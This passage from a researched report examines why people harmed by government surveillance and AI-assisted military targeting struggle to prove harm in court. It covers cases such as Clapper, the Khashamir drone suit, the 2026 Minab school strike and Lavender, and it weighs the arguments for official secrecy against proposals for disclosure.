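Criminal defendants should find it easier to prove surveillance. FISA requires the government to notify them if it plans to use evidence "obtained or derived from" surveillance under the act. In *Clapper*, the government's lawyer assured the justices that defendants would get this notice, and the majority cited the notice requirement as a way for people other than the plaintiffs to challenge Section 702.

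The Justice Department interpreted "derived from" so narrowly that no defendant was notified of Section 702 surveillance in the law's first five years. In October 2013, after the government's own lawyer in *Clapper* had objected to the practice, the first notice went to Jamshid Muhtorov, a refugee from Uzbekistan living in Colorado. The notice gave him the standing that Amnesty had lacked, but an appeals court upheld the surveillance in 2021.

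Agencies can also avoid giving notice through what they call parallel construction, which means finding the same evidence again by ordinary means. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intercepts and told agents to conceal the source. Police might be told to watch for a certain lorry and find their own reason to stop it, and the court file would then begin with a traffic offence. Border Patrol's pretext stops of flagged drivers have much the same effect.

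No similar law requires prosecutors to reveal that a case began with purchased location data. They must disclose evidence that helps the defence, but they decide what qualifies. Some judges have ordered more disclosure in cases involving face recognition. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to details of the software that had identified him, including its error rates.

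### What a family can do after a strike

Al-Rawi's brother could try several routes:

| What he could try | The main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Sue the United States for negligence | Congress has not agreed to such suits over harm in foreign countries or combat |
| Sue the officers who approved the strike | The government can usually replace them as defendant and claim its own immunity |
| Sue a company that supplied the software | Courts have given some suppliers the same protection in combat |
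| Ask a judge to declare the strike illegal | Judges may call it a political question |
| File a claim with the US military | The law on foreign claims excludes combat |
| Ask for a condolence payment | The military can refuse |

The first obstacle is sovereign immunity, under which people can sue the government for money only if Congress has consented. That consent excludes claims arising from combat, and courts have applied the exclusion to a computerised weapon before. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the makers of Aegis, the ship's combat system, which they said was defective. An appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992, reasoning that armed forces owe no duty of care to people they attack in war, even by mistake. A court might also dismiss a family's suit over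 an error in Maven. Iran's government, however, took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

According to Midpage's *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), an American drone killed five men in the Yemeni village of Khashamir in August 2012, including an imam and a policeman from the bin Ali Jaber family. Their relatives asked the court only for a declaration. They alleged a "signature strike", which FindLaw defines as an attack on unidentified people because of their pattern of behaviour. Software that scores people on their behaviour could pick out the same kind of target.

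The D.C. Circuit (2017) dismissed the family's case even though, at that stage, it had to accept everything they alleged as true, including that the strike had killed innocent people. Under the political question doctrine, judges leave some decisions to the president and Congress. The court had already applied the doctrine to military targets when it ruled against the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had bombed (Griffith, 2010). Proof that AI had misidentified the men in Khashamir would therefore probably not have helped their relatives. The court also dismissed the case before the government had to hand over any evidence about how it had chosen the men.

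Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one criticising the result. She asked, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" (quoted in Cohn). Loeb (2017), in *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, argues that the court was wrong to refuse to decide the case, because Congress had passed a law allowing suits over extrajudicial killings, and interpreting laws is a judge's job. The family might still have lost, since that law covers only people who act for a foreign government, but a court would have had to explain what the law allows. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017.

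The Foreign Claims Act compensates people abroad for some harm that American forces cause outside combat. If a soldier crashes a lorry into a house in Iraq, the owner can file a claim. The owner can't file one if a missile hits the house during an attack. The military may offer the family a condolence payment without admitting fault, but they have no right to demand one. Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million on such payments in 2020, and the Pentagon reported making none.

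### Europe's easier test

The European Court of Human Rights hears some challenges to secret surveillance from people who can't prove that anyone watched them. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), Roman Zakharov, a publisher in St Petersburg, objected to equipment that gave the security service direct access to phone networks. The judges let him challenge the law itself, because it could affect anyone with a phone and Russia offered no effective way to complain. Where a country has an effective complaints system, claimants must show that something about their situation puts them at risk of surveillance, but they don't have to prove that it happened. Zakharov won, but Russia changed little after his case or after Glukhin's later one over face recognition.

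Campaigners and journalists used the same approach in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), after Snowden's leaks about bulk interception by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The court found that the British system had violated privacy, partly because a minister approved the warrants with no independent check. It also found that the system gave journalists' sources too little protection. But it accepted that governments may intercept messages in bulk. By the time of the ruling, Parliament had already replaced the old law with one that involved judges. The claimants won their legal costs and a set of safeguards that later laws must meet, but they got no damages and did not learn from the judgment whether GCHQ had read their messages.

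Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal can examine secret files, and complaining to it is free. In 2015 it told Amnesty International that GCHQ had kept its intercepted messages for longer than the rules allowed. Two years earlier, Amnesty's American branch had lost a case in Washington because it could not prove that its messages were being intercepted. But most people who complain to the tribunal learn only that it has made no finding in their favour, which can mean either that nobody watched them or that the surveillance was legal.

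Relatives of the men killed in a drone strike in Khashamir sued in both the United States and Germany, and lost in both. They sued Germany because the United States relays drone signals through its base at Ramstein. Germany's Constitutional Court held a hearing on the strikes and rejected the complaint in July 2025. But it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a close enough connection to Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law.

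### The case for these barriers

The American government has good reasons for some of these rules. If anyone could sue over a policy they feared, judges would supervise much of what elected officials do. An open trial about surveillance could reveal whom an agency is watching or how it collects information. In war, judges know less than commanders about the threat, and officers who expect lawsuits may hesitate when a delay gets people killed.

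Critics reply that under these rules, an agency that breaks the law and hides it well is as safe from a lawsuit as one that obeys the law. The case that established the modern privilege, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), gives their argument some support. The widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report, and the Air Force said that releasing it would reveal secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The Air Force declassified the report decades later, and it described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment, although an appeals court later found that the Air Force had not committed fraud.

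The government's case against a hearing is strongest when a lawsuit would reveal whether it is watching a particular person. It is much weaker when an agency has admitted to a programme and the dispute is over whether the law allows it, as with purchased location data. Congress can't simply adopt the European test, because the Supreme Court derives standing from the Constitution. But Congress could require agencies to notify people once an investigation is over, which would give more people the proof they need to establish standing.

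### Recent suits that got further

Alain Vizcay Osorio could easily show an injury, because police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed him for cheque fraud after a false face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead in November 2026. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

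In Maine, an immigration agent filmed Colleen Fagan as she observed an operation and told her, "We have a nice little database", according to Protect Democracy's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports that ICE's acting head said no database was tracking US citizens. In March, a judge refused an emergency order, partly because he had seen no evidence of such a database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026).

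But the case continued, and the observers' lawyers could demand documents and question agents under oath. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) describes the results. An agent had put another observer, Carlyn Williams, into an investigative database, and the lawyers say border officers later detained her and her spouse because of the record. This is one side's account, and no ruling on the motion seems to be public as of early December. The observers learned about the record only because the judge let them look for evidence before deciding whether they had enough of it.

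The largest recent case on pooled data concerns SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. In 2025 the department linked it to Social Security records and let states check whole voter lists at once. The court rulings describe ordinary database matching, not AI, but the system combines data on a national scale. According to *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026), states ran more than 60 million voters through SAVE, and it flagged 21,000 as possible non-citizens. Some were citizens, including Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager. He lost his voter registration in Texas because he didn't answer a letter in time.

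In June, Judge Sooknanan ruled the new system illegal in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). She cited internal documents in which the department acknowledged that it was not complying with the Privacy Act. The Supreme Court suspended her ruling in September, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), on the grounds that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the Privacy Act for citizenship data.

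But the justices also found that the plaintiffs probably had standing. One member of the League lived in Louisiana, which used SAVE, and could show that her Social Security record did not reflect her citizenship. She would probably have had to produce more proof to stay registered, and the Court counted that as an injury. In *Clapper* the cost of avoiding surveillance had not counted, but those plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them. Timing matters too. Mealey's' *Split High Court Stays Injunction On Trump Voter Data And Mail Ballot Directive* (2026) reports that a month before the SAVE decision, the Court found that a group of states had probably sued too soon over an order to compile citizenship lists.

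Osorio, the Maine observers and the voters all had something to show a judge, such as an arrest, a video or a wrong record that a state was about to use. Their opponents were police and civilian agencies whose records were mostly unclassified. The woman who suspects that an agency bought her data has nothing similar to show unless the agency acts on the data in a way she can see.

Families of people killed abroad have made less progress, but some new suits over American attacks on boats may test the rules. Ecuadorian fishermen sued in November over a drone strike that sank their vessel, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Ecuadorian fishermen sue Trump administration over drone strike* (2026). The families of two Trinidadian men have sued under a law on deaths at sea, saying the men died in a strike in October 2025. Congress allows some maritime claims against the government, so these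 families have an argument that al-Rawi's brother lacks. The government may also have to persuade a judge that attacking suspected drug boats counts as war. No public evidence shows that AI helped choose the boats.

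## How the facts come out after a strike or a leak

People who get no answers from courts or official publications depend on journalists, researchers and officials who leak. The best-documented recent case is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within two weeks the public knew roughly what had gone wrong, but the Pentagon has still not published its findings.

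### The morning of the strike

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* uses satellite images to trace the change. A wall separated the school from the base by 2015, the school had its own entrance by early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Even the time of the strike is uncertain by more than half an hour. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but one father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first explosion threw him backwards. His sons,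 aged 7 and 8, died inside.

Videos of the ruined school spread on Telegram the same day. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School*, a reporter recalls learning of the strike within an hour of starting to look.

### Who knew what, and when

| When | Inside the military | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Some staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible | Telegram videos showed the ruined school |
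| First week of March | Two stages of a damage review pointed to the United States | A leak blamed US forces, and President Trump blamed Iran |
| 11 March | Investigators had a preliminary finding of outdated target data | News outlets reported the finding |
| April | An outside officer submitted the investigation's findings | No announcement |
| June and July | Central Command was still reviewing the findings | Reports described a missed note from 2019 and ignored warnings |
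| September | The report was nearly complete | Reports added overreliance on AI as a cause |
| October to early December | Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold the report | No published findings |

The first leak came on 5 March, when Reuters reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Two days later Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". ProPublica reports that the next day Bellingcat, an open-source research group, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting beside the school. Iran has no Tomahawks. On 11 March the New York Times reported the preliminary finding about old target data, and two sources gave Reuters a similar account, published in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026).

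Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March. He did not explicitly admit fault, but The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran* described the announcement as a tacit acknowledgement. The inquiry is a 15-6 investigation, which usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action, according to Reuters (2026).

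In May, Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In June, Trump said "I don't think it was us", according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for the full investigation, a public version, a plan to prevent similar mistakes and a briefing, all within a week (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Pentagon told reporters that the investigation was ongoing.

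Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story of 15 October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. No version of the report seems to be public as of early December.

The Pentagon has admitted a mistake much faster in the past. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted the error 19 days later. The New York Times had published a video investigation a week before the admission.

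Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September. It saw "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the attack was a war crime by the United States, because the school was clearly identifiable and the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

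### What officials knew within hours

In September several outlets reported that American officials had known within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. Press TV, which is Iranian state media, carried the claim on 19 September in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). A newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), repeated it the next day, linking to a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Bloomberg seems to be the original source, so the later versions don't independently confirm the claim.

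However, an official had similarly told Associated Press in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site, but needed time to verify Iran's claim that the building was a school. "Knew within hours" may therefore mean that staff could match the location to their own strikes before they understood what they had hit. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes a CNN source who said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

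After a strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its target. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that both were complete within a week of the Minab strike and pointed to the United States. Trump blamed Iran at about the same time. It is not public whether anyone had told him the findings.

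In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said a third-stage review almost always follows a notable strike, but nobody had ordered one for Minab by early July. One source said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone independent.

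The official's explanation is plausible, but the military had a good reason to quickly share what investigators learned. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran, and the interviews with people involved in the strike could have helped them avoid similar mistakes. Central Command let only a handful of officers see those interviews.

### The note that never reached the target database

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to the press reports the senators cited. Other staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

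The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. The Washington Post reports that each target has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, which may have made it easier for each to assume that the other was checking.

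The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times with the account of the missed note, but also mentions that the Defense Intelligence Agency was answering questions from Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times may have reprinted a Bloomberg story. If so, much of the public detail about the causes of the strike comes from one news organisation's sources, even though many outlets have published it.

The satellite images were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder, but their age probably doesn't explain the mistake by itself. Images from 2019 should have shown the wall, the separate entrance and the play area, which were all there by 2017. It seems more likely that nobody looked closely at a building the database already listed as military. Cohen adds that the databases contained warnings that information on some targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders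 approved strikes anyway for "expediency".

### How many people died

The prosecutor in Minab gives the lowest recent death count, 156. Crust News reports that this includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died.

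Other figures come from Iranian officials and state media, and vary a lot. American reports in March gave a minimum of either 165 or 175 deaths, and the senators used the higher number in July. State media soon settled on 168. That number became a political symbol, and Iran's footballers wore it on golden pins at the World Cup. Cohen attributes to state media a count of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. That count may come from mistaking the total of 168 deaths for the number of children.

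Published counts range from 156 to 182, but the upper end is probably too high, because Iran had little reason to lower its own count and Airwars reached nearly the same minimum by a different method. Many early reports called Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

### What is known about AI's part

US forces used Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, throughout the campaign, and the school building was on an American target list. Sources told The Washington Post that Maven suggested and ranked targets and gave their coordinates while the military planned the war. This does not establish that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defence official told the newspaper that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a list, because the United States had spent decades preparing for a war with Iran.

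Officials mostly blamed people for the strike. They told The New York Times (2026) that it probably resulted from a human error common in wartime, and Albergotti's sources blamed analysts who had missed changes in the satellite images.

Critics blamed speed and scale, since software had cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site, and Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

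More time might have helped, but that is far from certain, because staff had reviewed the site several times in earlier years, without the pressure of a war, and left the entry unchanged. A specialist assigned to look for schools would probably have been more likely to notice the mistake than a general reviewer with a few more hours.

In September, the Bloomberg investigation reported that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not do so for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company later added a function to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. Erfan treats this as a sign that the software had a dangerous gap. That may be right, but companies also improve products after accidents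 they did not cause.

If the Bloomberg account is accurate, both sides were partly right. People entered the wrong information and failed to correct it, but some also relied on software for a check it was not doing. This is a form of automation bias, even if no algorithm suggested bombing the building. However, the account is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of ignored warnings, since commanders who had seen those warnings did not need another from Maven. Perhaps the warnings reached commanders but not the staff who relied on Maven. The unpublished report might settle this.

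More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon does not seem to have answered publicly. It is also unknown whether Claude, the language model in Maven at the time, summarised any document about the site. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything and the reported findings list AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts.

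### How the US military counts civilian deaths

When someone reports that an American strike killed civilians, the command responsible normally compares the report with its own record of strikes. If no strike matches the place and time, the command usually closes the case. If a strike does match, staff examine video and other intelligence and decide whether it more likely than not harmed civilians. Serious cases can lead to a formal investigation like the one into Minab. Since 2018, a law has required the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties.

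Airwars researchers start by collecting local news, social media posts and relatives' accounts of a strike, and grade each case by the quality of its sources. They normally treat civilian deaths as likely when at least two credible sources report them. The military has better information about where its missiles went, but it rarely visits the site or interviews survivors.

These methods can produce very different totals. In the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the American-led coalition acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimated between about 8,200 and 13,200. Local reports can be wrong about who was a civilian or whose aircraft dropped the bomb, so errors by Airwars may explain some of the difference.

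Fieldwork suggests that the military missed many deaths. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published the results of visits to nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The visits covered a limited area, so the ratio may not hold for the whole war, but a few disputed cases could not explain a gap that large.

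Neither method of counting deaths normally shows whether AI helped choose the target. To find out, someone would have to match each death with the software's record of the strike, and only the military could do that.

### How Lavender became known

The public learned about Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as possible militants, from soldiers who had used it. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The magazines +972 and Local Call published his article on 3 April 2024, about six months after the army began relying heavily on the system. The magazines had shared the material with the Guardian, which published its own article the same day.

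In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200 wrote a book under a pen name about a machine that could rapidly produce thousands of targets. At a conference in 2023, an officer from the unit described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. These hints made the later article more credible, but they did not show how many people the army would mark as targets or how briefly officers would check them. Officers supplied those details for the article, and the army disputed them.

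### Five disclosures compared

| Case | How it came out | Delay | What officials or the company later confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school strike | Videos, satellite images and anonymous officials | 5 days for US responsibility, 11 for the old data, nearly 7 months for AI's reported role | That an investigation exists, but neither fault nor AI's role |
| Lavender | Six anonymous officers | About 6 months from heavy use | That a database exists, but not that AI identified militants |
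| Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud | Leaked company documents and insiders | About 3 years from first use | Microsoft confirmed the storage and AI services, but not what the recordings contained |
| Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app | Leaked emails | Less than 2 months from first use | The app's existence, supplier and starting date, 7 months after the leak |
| Anthropic's contract terms | News reports, the company's statement and a lawsuit | Nearly a year after the Pentagon got its own versions of Claude | The disputed terms, with officials' emails and a memo in court records |

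How long the facts take to come out probably depends on how much of a system outsiders can see. Anyone with a phone could film a destroyed school, and ICE agents scanned faces in public. Palestinians could not see that their calls were stored on Microsoft's servers. That took three years to come out, and only did because people inside the company and the Israeli intelligence services talked.

The delays in the table are also likely to be shorter than usual, because the table includes only cases that became public. A system that has run secretly since 2022 would not appear in it.

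Officials usually confirmed that a system or an investigation existed but did not accept the most serious claims about it. The Anthropic dispute produced much firmer evidence because the company sued, but it chose which parts of its case to publicise. If Claude was used to help watch or kill people, they or their families would learn almost nothing from this evidence.

### The limits of leaks

Most sources in these cases are anonymous, so readers can't judge what they could have known or why they spoke. In March The Washington Post's sources disagreed about what the Minab building was supposed to be. One said the military had listed it as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later reports described a naval facility. Outsiders could at least compare these claims with satellite images. Nobody outside the Israeli army can verify Lavender's reported 10% error rate,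 because the army has not released the sample that officers checked.

Sources have good reasons to hide their names. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked documents on drone strikes, which The Intercept published in 2015. The documents showed that during five months of an operation in Afghanistan, nearly 90% of the people killed were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison. American law gives some protection to employees who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or Congress, but very little to those who give secrets to a newspaper. Nearly all the people who spoke to ProPublica about civilian harm under Hegseth asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

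Most large American news organisations also lost access to the Pentagon in October 2025, when they gave up their passes rather than accept new rules on seeking unauthorised information. The coverage of Minab shows that sources still talk to reporters, but reporters may find fewer of them without access to the building.

Access was much worse in Iran. The government shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept out most foreign journalists. A Minab resident told the Associated Press that all the victims' parents had to attend a state funeral, and families feared punishment if they spoke out. Karyanipak gave his interview with a government-linked local media organisation present. By August a reporter could speak to Masoumeh Zakeri in Minab. In AFP's *Iranian parents still gripped by grief, six months after school strike* (2026), she talks about the last night she spent with her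 nine-year-old daughter.

Iran's government had its own reasons to keep attention on the school, and the strike left unusually good evidence, including a video of the missile. When a strike kills two farm workers on a rural road, the only evidence may be a burned car and the accounts of relatives whom no journalist ever meets, and Airwars can't count deaths that nobody reports. Israel barred foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently for at least the first two years of the war, so most reporting from the ground came from Palestinians who were themselves in danger.

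## Arguments for secrecy, and proposals for more disclosure

Politics may explain much of the Pentagon's delay over Minab, but governments also have good reasons to hide some facts about the AI they use in war and intelligence. Any proposal for more disclosure has to keep those facts secret and still give the people affected useful information.

### The case for secrecy

Enemies change their behaviour when they learn how they are being watched. In 1927 British ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government then switched to a cipher that British codebreakers could not break, and Britain lost most of its access to Soviet diplomatic messages for years.

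AI may make this problem worse. A wooden missile launcher that fools one analyst may not fool the next, but every copy of a model has the same blind spots until its developers retrain it. An enemy that knew these blind spots could disguise all its launchers the same way. Civilians might suffer too, since an enemy that learns the software ignores a certain kind of van has a reason to hide weapons in them.

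Disclosure can also expose sources. If an army explains that it attacked a house because of a tip, a militia may work out who knew about the house and kill the informant. The risk remains when software has combined the tip with other data, because even a partial explanation narrows the list of suspects.

Rivals of the United States disclose much less than it does. Chinese officers can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has to infer much of China's practice from leaks and procurement notices. Rostoum's essay for CEPA points out another difference: Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives, while American companies can refuse or set conditions. She leaves open whether this puts the United States at a disadvantage.

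Finally, voters can delegate oversight. Few people would read a weapon's test results even if they were public. Patients take medicines without reading the trial data because they trust a regulator to read it, and voters might reasonably want officials with security clearances to review the evidence on AI for them.

These arguments make a strong case for withholding particular facts, such as where a drone is searching, who supplied a tip or which camouflage defeats the software. They make a much weaker case for withholding a system's existence, its rules or its overall error rate. The Pentagon itself sometimes discloses more than this. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted in a lawsuit against xAI. The officer stated that a version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven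 during strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. If the Pentagon can reveal that during a tense year with Iran, it needs a specific reason to withhold similar information about its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

Delegating oversight to Congress also works only if its members know what to ask about. No committee of Congress is known to get regular notice of new targeting software, so the members whom voters trust to check it may not know it exists.

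### Secrets that a government could defend in public

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. This test allows some military secrecy because it applies to the principle behind an action, not to every detail. A government can announce that it never reveals where its drones are searching, and the secrecy will still work. But a policy of holding back reports on civilian deaths until after elections would fail if announced, because voters would punish the government anyway. If Hegseth's advisers delayed the Minab report to keep it from voters until after an election, the delay was unjust by Kant's test.

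The political theorist Dennis Thompson adapted this idea to democracies in his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy*. He argued that citizens don't have to know a secret, but they or their representatives must be able to debate whether the government should keep secrets of that kind. Under this standard, officials must do more than imagine that the public would agree with them, which is easy when nobody can object.

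David Pozen, a law professor, explained in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) why some secrets are harder to debate than others. A secret is shallow if people know that the government is withholding something and can roughly guess what it is. It is deep if a small group of officials hides even its existence. Most secrets fall somewhere between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they found out.

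Maven's recent accuracy is a shallow secret, because reporters have asked for the figures and the Pentagon has refused to release them. ICE's face recognition app was a much deeper secret until the leak of June 2025. People learned little about how the app worked from the inventory entry that followed, but they could use it to ask why ICE had no appeal process. Making a deep secret shallow can therefore improve accountability a lot while revealing little.

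There are exceptions, where a government has reason to hide that a capability exists at all. During the Second World War, the important secret at Bletchley Park was that Britain could read German ciphers, and the public did not learn this until the 1970s. An intelligence agency that finds a way to corrupt an enemy's targeting model would have the same reason to hide that the method exists. Thompson's approach could allow this if legislators agreed in advance when agencies may keep such secrets, who outside the agency must know and when the secrecy ends.

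### What governments owe to foreigners

Thompson's argument concerns citizens and their representatives, so it offers little to al-Rawi's family, who have no representatives in Washington. Defenders of secrecy can argue that officials have special duties to the people they govern. For example, a commander who got American soldiers killed by explaining a method to Iraqis would have betrayed people who depended on that commander. Secrecy also protects some foreigners, including informants whose names would otherwise become public.

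Writing about border controls in 2008, the philosopher Arash Abizadeh took a different view. He argued that a state must justify coercion to everyone it coerces, including non-citizens. A missile strike is a more extreme form of coercion than a border fence, so his reasoning would seem to apply to it too. Without limits, though, the argument would also entitle enemy soldiers to a say in battle plans.

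Civilians have a more modest claim. A government has a duty not to kill them carelessly, whatever their citizenship, and it can't show them that it met that duty if it never explains a death. Someone in al-Qaim with no link to the militia could accept that the United States hides the time of a raid, since a warning would reach the militia too. She would have much less reason to accept that, years later, the government still won't say what it hit or why. Foreigners' strongest claims are therefore to know the rules beforehand and to get an explanation afterwards, and the case for secrecy is also weakest for these two kinds of disclosure.

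People abroad whose messages an agency collects can make a similar claim to know the rules. Their claim to be told individually is weaker as long as a real target could use that notice to escape.

### What polls can and cannot settle

Recent polls mostly ask about AI in general, so they reveal little about which government secrets voters would accept. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, about six in ten wanted AI to play at least a small role in identifying suspects in a crime. Respondents could have been thinking of a detective who treats a face match as a lead or an agent who scans strangers in the street. About half had heard or read a lot about AI, but that doesn't show how many knew that agencies buy location data.

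In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults, about 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, over developing AI as fast as possible. The question was not specifically about weapons or spying, and people might answer differently if they thought an enemy was about to gain an advantage.

Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 experiment that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use such weapons to protect American troops. Without that context, opposition is common. In a 2020 Ipsos survey across 28 countries, 61% of people opposed the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 21% supported it.

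ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, reports that its 2026 national poll found "overwhelming concerns" among American voters. This is weak evidence because the group is describing its own poll, and the result may depend heavily on how the questions described the technology. A question about machines that kill on their own will probably alarm more people than one about a drone that keeps following a truck after its radio fails.

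None of these results shows how much secrecy people would accept if they understood the systems. A pollster could test this by giving half the respondents a short, accurate account of Maven or Webloc and comparing their answers with the other half's.

### Proposals compared

The main proposals differ in who would learn something and in what an enemy could do with it:

| Proposal | Who would learn what, and when | What an adversary might gain | Who would benefit most |
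|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of autonomous cyber operations | A legislative committee, within 72 hours of approval | A warning, if the notice leaked | Citizens, and indirectly civilians near the target |
| Deeks's law on high-risk AI | Congress gets regular reports and the public gets general explanations | Little, unless the reports leaked | Citizens |
| Published rules and error rates | Everyone, before or soon after use begins | Conditions in which the system fails, if the figures are too detailed | All the affected groups |
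| Delayed strike reviews | Everyone, some months after a strike | Some knowledge of older methods | People who live where strikes fall |
| Notice after surveillance | The person watched, once an investigation ends | Proof that the agency could watch them | Mostly people in the country |
| Limits in the 2027 defence bills | Pentagon staff and, for some provisions, Congress | Almost nothing | Civilians near strikes, if anyone uses the records |

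### Telling legislators about autonomous operations

Malik and colleagues would apply their 72-hour rule to offensive cyber operations that software can start without a person approving each attack and that might affect civilian infrastructure, such as a power grid. The notice would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed proportionality and established who was responsible. The committee would not get the underlying intelligence, but it could publish a redacted summary.

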